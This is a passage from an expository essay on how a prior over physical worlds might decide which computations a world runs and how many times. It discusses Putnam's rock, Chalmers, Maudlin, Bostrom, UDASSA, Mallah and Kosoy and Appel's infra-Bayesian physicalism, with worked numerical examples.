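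The result also depends on the reference machine, because one machine could have a short instruction that leads directly to a particular Boltzmann brain. But a machine would need millions of bits of special information to overturn the result. Finney's unproven conjecture about worlds and locators is a greater source of uncertainty. If it is false, most of the weight may belong to neither an ordinary observer nor a Boltzmann brain.

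## Which computations a physical world runs

A prior could identify the reasoner by its computation instead of its location. If the reasoner is a program that has received certain data, then a world contains the reasoner if something in it runs that program on those data, whether in neurons or in silicon. No hypothesis has to specify the reasoner's location. But a world hypothesis describes only physical states, so the prior also needs a rule for which programs those states run. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out "implementation." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that the mathematical theory of computation does not cover this relation, because it studies computation in the abstract.

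### Labelling a rock

The simplest rule is the simple mapping account. In the version that *Computation in Context* (2024) gives, a physical system implements a machine if there is a function f from physical states to machine states for which the following always holds:

if f(p1) = m1, and the machine's rules take m1 to m2, then the system goes from p1 into a state p2 with f(p2) = m2

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object satisfies this rule for every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed table of which state follows which. A convenient automaton for trying out the proof is a wheel that Alan Turing described, which Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, also uses. The wheel clicks round through three positions, q1, q2 and q3, and then starts again. To show that a rock implements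 it for six minutes:

1. Let s1 be the set of exact physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s6. The rock never returns to exactly the same state, so these sets don't overlap.
2. Write down six clicks of the wheel: q1, q2, q3, q1, q2, q3.
3. Label every state in s1 or s4 as q1, every state in s2 or s5 as q2, and every state in s3 or s6 as q3.
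4. Check the rule. After each minute labelled q1 comes one labelled q2, after q2 comes q3, and after q3 comes q1.

The rock only had to keep changing. Swapping the labels q2 and q3 would give a wheel that turns the other way. A chess program needs many more labels and a longer stretch of time, but the steps are the same.

The proof needs states that never repeat. The one-dot ring of four cells returns to its starting state at step 5, so a labelling would have to call that state q1 at step 1 and q2 at step 5. Putnam argues that ordinary objects never repeat a state because light and gravity from their surroundings keep changing them.

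John Searle reached a similar conclusion without a proof. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he says the wall behind him is running Wordstar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that a brain runs. Searle grants that a stricter definition of computation could probably avoid this result. His deeper objection is that somebody always has to assign the 0s and 1s, because they are not physical features like mass.

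If a rock runs every program, then every world with something like a rock in it contains every observer, with every possible stream of data. The data then have the same likelihood in all these worlds, so they can't favour one over another, as with the equally weighted readings of the ring of cells.

The posterior would therefore concentrate on the simplest world with a long enough history. A world that contains only an ever-increasing counter might take 50 bits to describe, while Hutter guesses that known physics takes 16,000 bits. The counter world would then remain more probable by a factor of 2^15,950.

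Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind consists in running the right program. The difficulty for world priors doesn't depend on that theory, because a prior might use programs only to find the reasoner's data. But most of the replies come from people defending computational theories of mind. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen replies and says that they generally try to add conditions to the mapping.

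### What the system would have done

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that Putnam's labels fit only the states the rock actually went through. If the sun had come out in the third minute, the rock might have entered a state with no label. The labels also leave out any part of the machine's table that this run didn't use. Turing's wheel, for example, has a brake, and a real wheel would stop if someone applied it. Chalmers therefore requires that, for every line of the table that takes a state m1 to a state m2, the system would go from any state labelled m1, however it got there, into a state labelled m2.

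This condition affects what can represent a world. A bare history, such as Schmidhuber's string of successive states, doesn't determine what would have happened under other circumstances. Two sets of laws can produce the same history but differ in what would have happened otherwise, so the same string could contain an observer under one set and not under the other. A prior that uses this condition must assign weights to laws, or to laws together with starting states.

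Chalmers then shows that the condition alone is too weak. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose also that an automaton has two separate loops, one between A and B and the other between C and D. We can label the clock's successive states A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and C, D, C, D and so on when it is at 2. Even if the dial is at 1, the object would have gone from C to D had the dial been at 2, so it satisfies every line of the automaton's state-transition table. An object with a dial and a clock that never runs out therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain a dial, since a mark on a rock can serve as one, and probably a reliable clock as well.

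Chalmers replies that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, because they can only go through a fixed sequence of states. Allowing inputs restricts the choice of labels less than one would hope. For example, a device might print 0 whatever number someone types, and also have a dial and a record of everything typed so far. Because the record is different after every sequence of inputs, one can again label the device's states so that it implements an automaton that tests whether each number is prime and prints 0 regardless of the answer.

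His remedy is to use a combinatorial-state automaton, in which each state is a list of components, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate region for each component and follow the automaton's transition rules for every combination of component values. Ten two-valued components have 1,024 combinations, and a rock's regions won't respond to one another in the required way for all of them.

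Even this definition admits some false cases. Suppose a system has three regions, each holding a string of symbols, and at every step each region replaces its string with all three strings joined together. Each region then fully records what all three held before, so one can choose labels that satisfy the transitions of any three-component automaton. The strings triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times their original length. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system is likely to work this way, but leaves open how to exclude such systems in principle.

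They are harder to set aside under a universal prior, because it covers worlds with other physics and of any size. "Join all the strings and copy the result everywhere" is a very short program. Specifying 100 billion regions instead of three adds a few dozen bits, and the resulting world implements every automaton with 100 billion components. It would outweigh our world by nearly as much as the counter did. A speed prior would penalise it heavily for its growth, but without one the definition needs the extra condition Chalmers was looking for. He suggests requiring one uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, though he doesn't say exactly what "uniform" means.

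Conditions of this kind exclude most transition tables. An automaton with ten states and no input has 10^10 possible tables. If a physical system has ten states and a fixed rule, relabelling its states can match at most 10! = 3,628,800 of those tables, or less than 0.04 percent. With a hundred states, the fraction is at most about 10^-42.

Chalmers's conditions on implementation may still allow too much. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir argues that they let one system implement several complex automata at once, so it might have several minds. Whether each of these should count separately in a prior is another dispute. Shagrir also mentions an argument from the 1970s by Ian Hinckfuss, who proposed that a bucket of water in the sun could implement the organisation of a human being if its states were grouped suitably. The bucket is a more serious candidate than Putnam's rock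 because its roughly 10^26 molecules do act on one another. But no one has given a labelling of either Hinckfuss's bucket or Searle's wall that would pass Chalmers's test, and Chalmers thinks the wall would almost certainly fail.

### Machinery that never moves

If implementation depends on what would have happened, it also depends on parts that do nothing during the actual run. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, illustrates this with two imaginary machines. The first, Klara, is an ordinary clockwork computer whose tape is a row of water troughs, full for 1 and empty for 0. We run Klara once on a particular tape, note the order in which Klara visits the troughs, and rearrange the troughs to match. If Klara visits a trough twice, we put a second trough at the later place and connect the two with a pipe.

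The other machine, Olympia, is at first just an arm that sweeps along the row, filling and emptying troughs exactly as Klara did. The arm moves the same way whatever the troughs contain, so it isn't running Klara's program. To fix this, we put a float in each trough and chain it to a copy of Klara, jammed in the state Klara would be in at that step. If a trough holds the wrong amount of water, its float moves, the chain frees that copy, and the copy finishes the computation. Olympia now does what Klara's program requires on any tape, although on the original tape no float moves and every copy stays jammed.

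Maudlin uses Olympia to argue against the theory that running the right program produces conscious experience. On that theory, Olympia with the idle copies might have a toothache while the arm alone has none. But he thinks that experience at any moment depends only on the physical activity at that moment, and the activity is identical in the two cases. He also imagines the chains slowly rusting until they would snap if pulled. The theory implies that the toothache would have to stop at some point, though the machine's activity has not changed.

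Bishop makes a similar argument. A robot with a flexible program looks at a red square throughout an experiment. We remove the branches of the program that the robot doesn't use, one at a time, until it can only run through a fixed series of states. If the original robot sees red and the final one sees nothing, then removing some unused branch must have changed the robot's experience. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that unused branches can't affect experience, and therefore that if the robot is conscious, the rock is too.

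*Computation, Consciousness, and "Computation and Consciousness"* points out that Maudlin's argument doesn't rely on rocks running every program, since he assumes that conditions on what a system would have done in other circumstances can rule that out. The two problems are awkward to solve together because a rock would again count as running every program if these conditions were dropped, but if they are kept, whether a machine runs a program can depend on whether a chain it never uses has rusted.

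Suppose a prior covers two worlds that differ only in whether Olympia's chains are sound or rusty, and the reasoner is the program she runs. The reasoner's existence would then prove that the chains are sound, although no event in either world depends on their condition. This is odd but not contradictory. Running a program may be a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that never falls. Maudlin accepts that intelligence looks more like a disposition than a toothache does, but he finds it hard to believe that the same movements could solve a problem intelligently when Olympia's chains are sound and stupidly when they are rusty. His objection seems stronger against using the criterion to decide where there is experience than against using it only to decide where a program is running.

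### Causes, functions and information

Maudlin suggests that physical activity must directly support the relations among a program's states. That excludes Olympia's idle copies. But every brain has neurons that are silent at a given moment, so a usable rule would have to specify which silent parts belong to the computation.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini proposes a mechanistic account, on which a system computes only if it is a mechanism with the function of processing certain states according to a rule. As *Review of Physical Computation* explains, he separates the claim that every physical system computes something from the claim that every system performs every computation. Only the second claim would undermine a world prior, and the mechanistic account rules it out. A rock, for example, doesn't compute chess moves, because none of its parts have that function.

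But functions are hard to find in a bare description of a world. A heart has the function of pumping blood because of what pumping does for an animal, or because of how hearts evolved. If a prior locates observers by which programs run, defining it would first require identifying the organisms and what is good for them, or the designers and what they wanted. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) denies on related grounds that a rock computes its own trajectory, since nothing in the rock reliably preserves the transitions of "the intended abstract process". A world hypothesis includes nobody outside the world who could intend a process.

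In *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini add an information-theoretic condition on mappings called physical-computational equivalence. The physical states must carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the computational states do. Suppose an automaton can enter q3 from either q1 or q2. Its being in q3 then doesn't reveal which state came before. If a rock's states are labeled after the fact to match the automaton's, the rock's exact physical state does reveal this, because the rock is never in the same state twice. The physical states carry too much information, so the mapping fails. In *Descriptive Strength and the Adequacy of Implementation Claims*, they call a mapping weak if it lacks this equivalence, robust if it has it, and strong if it is also usable.

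This condition addresses the central feature of Putnam's trick without mentioning purposes, but it depends on which physical states one considers. If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact state of a working computer and its surroundings also determines its past, including the heat that each erased bit gave off. The condition can therefore hold only for quantities that someone has selected, such as the voltages at certain points. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) raises the same objection to mechanistic accounts, where the physical facts leave open how to divide up the states and where the system ends.

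### Limits on the labelling

Another reply is that the computation happens in labeling the rock's states, not in the rock. Suppose someone wanted to use a waterfall to play chess. They would have to encode the position on the board as a starting state of the water, let it fall, and decode the result into a good move. Given how waterfalls behave, the encoding and decoding would almost certainly have to work out the move themselves. The player would then do just as well without the waterfall, whereas a player who relies on a chess computer would play worse without it. Nobody has proved this about waterfalls, but if it's true, it distinguishes the waterfall from the computer without reference to anyone's interpretation.

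Complexity theorists face a similar problem when they ask whether one fairly easy problem can be translated into another. A powerful enough translation procedure could solve the first problem itself without using the second, so they allow only procedures with too little memory to do that. The natural rule for implementation is that the labelling must be too weak to carry out the computation alone. This rule is precise for problems of growing size, such as chess on ever larger boards. But an observer's life is a single finite run, and a large enough lookup table can label any finite run with no computation beyond the lookup.

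One can limit the length of the labelling instead. The shortest labelling that finds an observer in a rock counts the minutes, runs the observer's program for that many steps, and uses the result as the label, so it has to contain the program and its data. Suppose these take 10 million bits, while a labelling that reads the same program's states off a living brain takes 20,000 because the brain already holds the memories. A limit of 100,000 bits would then count the brain as running the program, but not the rock.

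A limit of about 100,000 bits on the length of the labelling would let every rock run every program that, together with its data, fits within the limit. That seems harmless for thermostats, but not if some simple observers also fit. One could instead require the labelling to be much shorter than whatever it reads out, but would then have to specify how much shorter. Either way, some systems will have labellings just under the limit on one reference machine and just over it on another. The invariance theorem keeps the difference between machines below a constant, but a difference of 20 bits is enough to determine whether a world with such a borderline system contains the reasoner.

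A weight that decreases with the length of the labelling avoids the sudden jump. If a labelling of n bits has weight 2^-n, the brain in the example has 2^9,980,000 times the weight of the rock, and having 10^50 rocks in the world reduces that exponent by only 166. Reasonable changes of language hardly affect this comparison. But a labelling weighted by its length acts as a locator, so the prior again adds the description length of an observation channel to that of the world, which finding observers by their computations was supposed to make unnecessary.

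Another question is why the length of the mapping should matter. A commenter on *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* objects that the mapping is inert, so any thinking must go on in the popcorn, however long the mapping is. But the popcorn does the same thing whichever program one reads into it, so its activity gives no reason to pick one program over the rest. *Computation in Context* accepts that every system may implement everything, but replies that people always have a particular labelling in mind, relative to which a claim about implementation can be true or false. That works for engineers talking about a laptop, but when defining a prior over worlds, there is no conversation to supply the labels. One attraction of Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform is that its criterion uses beliefs about the outputs of programs instead of a labelling.

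## Counting repeated runs of the same computation

A prior that weights worlds by their observers requires a count of how many times each program runs, even if there is a settled rule for which programs a world runs. Two laptops in different rooms running the same program are clearly two runs. Other arrangements of matter are harder to count, and people also disagree about whether a second run of the same experience adds anything.

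### One experience or two

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. The only explicit defence of Unification he found was by the philosopher Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains on an operating table exchanging parts until all their matter has changed places. You never seem to cross the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout.

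His own argument against Unification is partly ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and in an infinite universe, where chance processes would produce every possible brain state somewhere, nobody could cause pain that wouldn't have existed anyway. In a 2008 mailing-list post, someone signing as Bruno calls this argument "wishful thinking" and replies that ethics still applies because some histories are rarer than others, even if all of them occur.

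Bostrom's other argument matters more for a world prior. Suppose one observer in a million misreads the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. Under a theory that puts it at 2.7 kelvin, nearly everyone reads 2.7 and a few people read 3.1. Under a theory that puts it at 3.1, the proportions are reversed. A reading of 2.7 therefore favours the first theory by about a million to one. But this calculation counts people with identical experiences separately. If Unification is true and the universe is large enough to contain every possible experience, there is exactly one of each experience under both theories, so the reading favours neither. A defender of Unification could answer, much as Bruno does, that one experience can carry more weight than another. The reading would then be evidence again, but the defender would again have to explain what the weight depends on.

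### A computer that becomes two

If Duplication is true, there should be some point at which one mind becomes two. Bostrom looks for it in a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program:

1. Signals pass along the wires as usual.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through every wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. We insert a thin sheet of insulation along the plane.
4. We pull the two halves apart and adjust the power supply, which leaves two complete computers.

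Bostrom places the duplication at step 3, when the insulation is added, because imagining a plane changes nothing and step 4 only moves apart two systems that already work separately. Before step 3, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would have sent current around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond to a change in its own inputs without affecting the other.

SIA multiplies a world's weight by its number of matching observers. If two equally simple worlds differ only in whether the reasoner's computer contains the insulation, the insulated world is twice as probable under SIA, although every signal is the same in both. Slicing the wires into a thousand insulated layers would make it a thousand times as probable. As with Maudlin's rusting chains, the insulation changes only what would have happened under other circumstances.

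We can also insulate the computer one component at a time. Larger and larger parts of it then run separately, and Bostrom thinks that larger and larger fragments of the experience exist twice. Each fragment still exists a whole number of times. But suppose we insert a leaky sheet of insulation through the entire computer at once, so that at each moment a signal crosses with some probability. As we reduce that probability from 1 to 0, the computer goes from one run to two, and no fragment of the experience doubles before the rest.

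A single unreliable computer raises the same problem. If each logic gate has a 99 percent chance of giving the right output, a program with a million gate operations would finish without an error about once in 10^4,365 attempts. When no error occurs, a computer with perfect gates certainly runs the program, while one whose gates output random bits only imitates a run by luck. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience disappears at some exact level of reliability between these extremes. He concludes that its quantity declines smoothly as reliability falls, so a computer might produce 0.85 of an experience, and a partly divided one 1.78. The experience wouldn't feel fainter, just as a person's pain doesn't feel fainter when an identical pain elsewhere stops.

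The number might instead be indeterminate. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, reject the assumption that the number of subjects must always be a definite whole number. A prior can use fractions more easily than indeterminate numbers, since SIA can multiply a world's weight by 1.78 as easily as by 2. But Bostrom gives no formula for converting a gate's reliability into a fraction, and different formulas would give different odds between worlds.

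Existing hardware makes runs hard to separate. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors…*, points out that clusters of chips running language models often interweave the computations for many chat responses. Even if each computation would be conscious in isolation, it is unclear whether it would still be conscious when mixed with the others.

### Weighting without counting

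UDASSA gives each observer-moment the total weight of the programs that output it, and it does not require deciding where one run ends and the next begins. Like Unification, it treats an experience as a single pattern, but *Summary of UDASSA* stresses that even exact copies add to the pattern's weight.

Suppose a world takes 16,000 bits to describe, and a 4,000-bit locator picks out a single atom-thick layer of a computer in that world and reads off the experience it is running. That experience has weight 2^-20,000. If a second layer runs the same signals, another 4,000-bit locator can pick it out. The two locators together give the experience weight 2^-19,999, the same as a single locator one bit shorter, so doubling the copies doubles the weight.

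| Arrangement | Number of experiences on Bostrom's view | UDASSA weight |
|---|---|---|
| one layer | 1 | 2^-20,000 |
| two layers in contact | 1 | 2^-19,999 |
| two layers with insulation between them | 2 | 2^-19,999 |
| two layers far apart | 2 | 2^-19,999 |
| 1,024 layers in contact | 1 | 2^-19,990 |

Splitting the computer now makes no difference, so it doesn't matter exactly when the split happens. The thickness of the circuits matters instead, for the same reason that larger minds get more weight in Finney's account. If two equally simple worlds differ only in how thick the reasoner's circuits are, UDASSA gives more weight to the world with thicker circuits, even though the reasoner could never notice the difference from the inside. A world where the circuits have 1,024 layers gets 1,024 times the weight of a world where they have one.

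It is hard to believe that thickness matters this much. Suppose someone running on two layers must choose between losing one layer and a coin toss that shuts down both on tails. Each option halves the expected weight of their future experiences, so UDASSA gives them no reason to prefer either. Most people would choose to lose a layer, since they wouldn't feel it, while the coin toss might end their life. One can accommodate this preference by treating the weights as measures of how much to care about an experience, which people may adjust, but someone who wants to use the weights as probabilities can't adjust them this way.

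The effect of thickness also depends on the kind of locator. A locator could start from the computer's position at an earlier time and follow it forward. If the computer then lost a layer, the instructions for following it would hardly change, and neither would its weight. If the computer divided into two working halves, the locator would need about one more bit to specify which half to follow, so each half would get half the weight. With this kind of locator, a later copy adds nothing to the total weight. Nobody has shown which kind of locator is shortest for a realistic observer, and the answer may depend on the reference machine.

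UDASSA also doesn't connect one observer-moment to the next. If you are copied today and the copy is copied tomorrow, three people will remember being you. You might give yourself a 1/2 chance of ending up as the original, because the first copying was a fair split, or a 1/3 chance, because there are three people at the end. UDASSA gives each of the three a weight but doesn't determine which of them you should expect to become.

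### When two runs are independent

In *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, Mallah (2007) keeps the idea of counting and tries to specify exactly what to count. He starts from the premise that the probability of an experience should be proportional to the number of times the physical world runs the corresponding computation.

Counting every valid labelling of the physical states as a separate run gives implausibly large totals. Suppose a computer uses switches that can take any whole-number value from −n to n. All of them are set to 7 or −7, and the computer treats only the sign as a bit. One labelling might recognise switches with magnitudes 1, 3 and 7, and another those with magnitudes 7 and 12. There are 2^(n−1) sets of magnitudes that include 7, and each gives a valid labelling. With n = 100, one machine would count as about 6 × 10^29 runs. Mallah remarks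 that a being with such a "large switch brain" could demand voting rights in proportion to that count.

The labellings all read the same switches, so they can't start in different states. Mallah therefore counts the largest possible set of labellings that are independent of one another, and considers several definitions of independence:

- Each labelling depends on separate physical information, so that together they amount to one large computation containing many copies.
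- With suitable initial conditions, each run could start in any of its states, whatever states the others started in.
- The runs may share a starting state if they end in different ranges of physical values.

Under the second definition, the case with the switches counts as one run. It also seems to match Bostrom's view of the copper wires, because a different signal in the upper half could spread to the lower half until the insulation went in.

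Repetition in time is less clear. If a machine goes through states A, B, A, B, the step from A to B seems to happen twice. But changing the first A would also change the second, so the two steps aren't independent and count as one. Mallah finds this strange but possibly right, because repeating a calculation produces nothing new. He adds that if every mathematical universe exists, this rule could help explain why simple universes that cycle forever don't contain most observers. The rule wouldn't stop SIA's sum from diverging, however, because runs side by side could have started differently and so still count separately.

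### Recovering quantum probabilities

Quantum mechanics provides a test of Mallah's count. In the many-worlds interpretation, each branch of the quantum state has a number called its amplitude. The Born rule, which experiments confirm, makes an outcome's probability proportional to the square of the amplitude's size. Suppose two outcomes have squared amplitudes of 0.9 and 0.1. If each branch contains one run of the observer's program, counting gives both outcomes a probability of 1/2, instead of the 0.9 and 0.1 that the Born rule gives.

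This would be a serious problem for a world prior. After 1,000 such measurements, a typical record has about 900 results of the first kind. The Born rule gives such a record a probability of about 2^-469, while equal counting gives it 2^-1,000. Even if the laws of quantum mechanics were exactly right, any rival that made the right predictions and took fewer than about 531 extra bits to describe would end up with a higher posterior probability.

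Counting branches also gives too much weight to later times. If every branching doubled the number of runs, almost all of a person's runs would come late in life. Mallah noted in 2007 that someone reasoning this way should have been nearly certain that it was not 2007.

Mallah looks for a way to make the count follow the Born rule. One proposal applies the second definition of independence and divides the quantum state into perpendicular components of equal size. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a branch is the sum of the squared lengths of its components. If each component has a squared length of 0.001, the first branch contains 900 and the second 100, as the Born rule requires. As the components shrink, their numbers go to infinity but the ratio stays at 9 to 1. Mallah accepts that the objection that he chose equal components because they give the right answer has some merit.

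Another proposal requires each run to stand out from the noise of faint background waves. If a run draws on a volume V of the space of possible configurations, its signal grows in proportion to the amplitude times V, but random noise grows only with the square root of V. Doubling the amplitude therefore lets a run work in a quarter of the volume, so four times as many runs fit. This gives the square in the Born rule if the noise is the same in every branch. In Mallah's counterexample, someone launches a rocket only if a measurement gives a certain result. The launch puts that branch in an unusual configuration with few others nearby, so it has less noise, which would make the result more likely than the Born rule allows.

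Mallah concludes that counting computations is compatible with the Born rule under certain assumptions, but doesn't claim to have derived the rule. UDASSA can include the rule in the locator, as a short instruction to select configurations in proportion to squared amplitude. Squared amplitude is simpler to use than unsquared size, because the sum of the squares stays constant as the quantum state evolves. But this simplicity only makes the Born rule a simple hypothesis that fits the data, much like a law of physics.

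### Weighting every interpretation

Oesterheld's aim in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) was ethical. He wanted to add up how well a world satisfies the preferences of everyone in it. He models the world as a cellular automaton, in which nothing is labelled as an agent, so he considers every finite set of cells at every time step and asks how plausibly each one has a given goal.

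He answers with Bayes' rule. A goal is a utility function u, which assigns a value to each possible history of the world, and the probability that a structure has that goal is

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

Here P(u) is higher for simpler goals, and P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise u would have chosen this structure. For example, suppose that the only possible goals are indifference to everything, with prior probability 0.9, and keeping a certain pattern alive, with prior probability 0.1. An indifferent designer would choose this structure with probability 0.001, and a designer who wanted to keep the pattern alive would choose it with probability 0.1. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.0009 and 0.01, so the probability that the structure has the goal of keeping the pattern alive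 is about 92 percent. Oesterheld expects structures such as rocks to be rated almost entirely indifferent, so that they hardly affect the total.

A world prior could use the same method with programs in place of goals. We would then only need to say how strongly to interpret something as running a program, not whether it runs one. But Oesterheld's sum has no test of independence, and it counts overlapping structures separately. If we enlarge an agent by one cell that has two possible values and makes no difference to any goal, P(structure | u) halves for every goal and the 92 percent stays the same. The enlarged structure therefore counts as another agent with the same goal. With 100 irrelevant cells nearby, the sum includes the agent 2^100 times, and in an infinite grid infinitely many times. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* similarly asks whether, if the whole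 of China formed a collective mind, China minus one person would be another.

Oesterheld acknowledges that the sum can diverge, that its value can depend on the order of the terms, and that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate it. He suggests comparing two histories term by term and adding up the differences, which can sometimes rank them even when both totals are infinite. That doesn't help a prior that uses such totals as weights, because converting weights to probabilities requires dividing by their sum.

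## How infra-Bayesian physicalism decides which computations are run

Most of the trouble with rocks came from the freedom to choose how to label their states. In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), which doesn't use a labelling, the world runs a program if the physical world would be different had the program's output been different. For example, a screen somewhere would show another number. If nothing would change, the world need not be running the program.

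A reasoner can be uncertain about the outputs of programs, just as it can about physics. Mathematics determines each output, so it couldn't really have been different, but nobody knows the output of every program. IBP builds its test from beliefs about both physics and program outputs.

### Computational universes and physical states

A computational universe assigns one output to every program on a finite list, where each program has finitely many possible outputs. If the list has two programs that each output 0 or 1, there are four computational universes: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of them is correct, and the reasoner may not know which. Γ is the set of all computational universes for the list.

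Some programs run forever and have no output, but each computational universe assigns each of them an output. Kosoy tells Filan that this is harmless because no physical event could reveal that the assigned output was wrong.

The physical side of a hypothesis is Φ, the bare finite set of states described earlier. Each state can stand for a world's entire history. The hypothesis is a joint belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. For example, if you believe your computer works, your belief connects the output of the program you are running to the number that will appear on the screen.

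### Beliefs without exact probabilities

The joint belief represents Knightian uncertainty as a set of probability distributions with no weights assigned to them. An agent with such a belief judges each option by its highest expected loss over the set, where lower losses are better.

Suppose all you know about rain is that its probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Getting wet is a loss of 10, and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 5 whatever the weather. Without the umbrella, the worst expected loss is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so you take it to minimize your worst expected loss. Someone who averaged the range to 0.4 would expect a loss of 4 without the umbrella and leave it at home. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces the use of sets of probabilities like this range to Levi and Walley's work on imprecise probability.

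Kosoy argues against averaging with the example of a reasoner that receives a long string of bits. It has several hypotheses about the even-numbered bits, one of which is right, but no idea about the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian might treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses. If they follow some other pattern, the mismatch can stop the reasoner from learning the rule for the even bits. If the reasoner instead uses a set that allows every pattern of odd bits, its worst-case guarantee still holds. This is useful for world priors because, as Soares points out, a reasoner can't compute the whole of a world that contains it, so some of that world will always be like the odd bits.

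IBP also allows contributions, which assign each possibility a number from 0 to 1, with a total of at most 1. A contribution can represent a supposition without changing the probabilities of the possibilities that remain. For example, if you believe a coin is fair and suppose that it lands heads, you can assign 1/2 to heads and 0 to tails. The missing 1/2 is the probability that the supposition excluded. A probability distribution can't represent this because its total must be 1.

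An ultracontribution, Θ, is a non-empty set of contributions that meets three conditions:

- It is convex, so it includes every weighted average of its members.
- It is downward closed, so lowering any of the numbers in a member gives another member.
- It is closed, so it includes the limits of its own sequences.

For a loss function f, the worst-case expected loss is

Θ(f) = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(z) × f(z)

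where z runs over the possibilities. A physicalist hypothesis is a set Φ together with an ultracontribution on the pairs (y, x) that includes at least one full probability distribution.

### What the physical world leaves open

IBP uses a third object, α, to describe which programs run. This object is the set of computational universes compatible with the physical world. A program runs if its output is the same in every universe in α.

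*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren and Kosoy, 2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If every computational universe in α gives 63, the world computes 7 × 9. If one gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has ever done the calculation in their head, typed it into a working calculator, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose a program outputs a digit and a light shows only whether the digit is odd. If the light shows that it is, the digit is odd in every member of α, but it is not the same digit in all of them. Or suppose a machine compares the one-bit outputs of two programs and records only whether they match. If they match, α is {00, 11}, so by this definition neither program runs, even though the equality of their outputs has left a physical trace.

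### The bridge transform

A hypothesis contains no α, so something has to supply it. The bridge transform, Br, turns a belief about pairs (y, x) into a belief about triples (y, α, x). A contribution θ on the triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it passes two tests:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr(χ(s∗θ)) belongs to Θ.

Here s∗θ relabels the computational universes, moving the weight of (y, α, x) to (s(y), α, x). Then χ deletes the weight of any triple in which s(y) lies outside α. Finally, pr drops α and adds up the weights for each pair (y, x).

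α is supposed to list the computational universes compatible with the physical world. If it does, we can exchange one member of the list for another, and the original hypothesis must still allow the resulting belief. If the hypothesis rules out the result of some exchange, then α is too large, and the physical state determines more about the programs than α implies.

Kosoy and Appel didn't arrive at the definition from this intuition, and they argue for it mostly from its mathematical properties. For instance, suppose the hypothesis fixes one program's output as a function of the others' outputs. We then get the same result whether we include that program in the list from the start or leave it off, apply the transform, and work out afterwards whether it runs.

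### A lamp that partly depends on a program

Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp. The hypothesis gives no probabilities for the output, but it does give probabilities for the lamp:

| Output | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose the program outputs 0. The program is unrealised when α is {0, 1}, because the physical world then allows either output. Let a be the weight on this α when the lamp is on, and b the weight when it is off.

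Without any relabelling, the weights must fit the row for output 0, so a is at most 0.9 and b is at most 0.1. Relabelling everything as output 1 deletes all the weight on α = {0}, since 1 isn't in that set, and moves a and b to output 1. They must then also fit the row for output 1, so a is at most 0.3 and b is at most 0.7. The largest values that meet both sets of limits are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the program is unrealised with probability at most 0.4. The other 0.6 goes to "lamp on" with α = {0}, where the program runs.

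The limit comes from the overlap between the two rows. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences, which here is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* shows that for any program with two outputs, under the same total ignorance about which output is correct, the highest probability that the program is unrealised is 1 minus this distance.

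A simple mechanism would produce these numbers. With probability 0.6, the lamp is wired to the program and comes on only if the output is 0. With probability 0.4, the lamp's behavior doesn't depend on the program, and it comes on with probability 0.75.

### Why the rock need not run everything

If both rows are the same, the distance is 0 and the program can be unrealised with probability 1. This is the case for Putnam's rock. Suppose someone has labelled the rock's states to match a chess program that plays a certain move. If the program had output a different move, that person would have written different labels, but the rock would have gone through the same states.

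Chalmers's conditions are also counterfactual, but they involve changes to the physical system, such as the sun coming out. In IBP, the change is to the program's output, so idle machinery matters much less. In Maudlin's story, someone runs Klara first to find the order of the troughs, so their arrangement depends on Klara's program whether Olympia's chains are sound or rusty.

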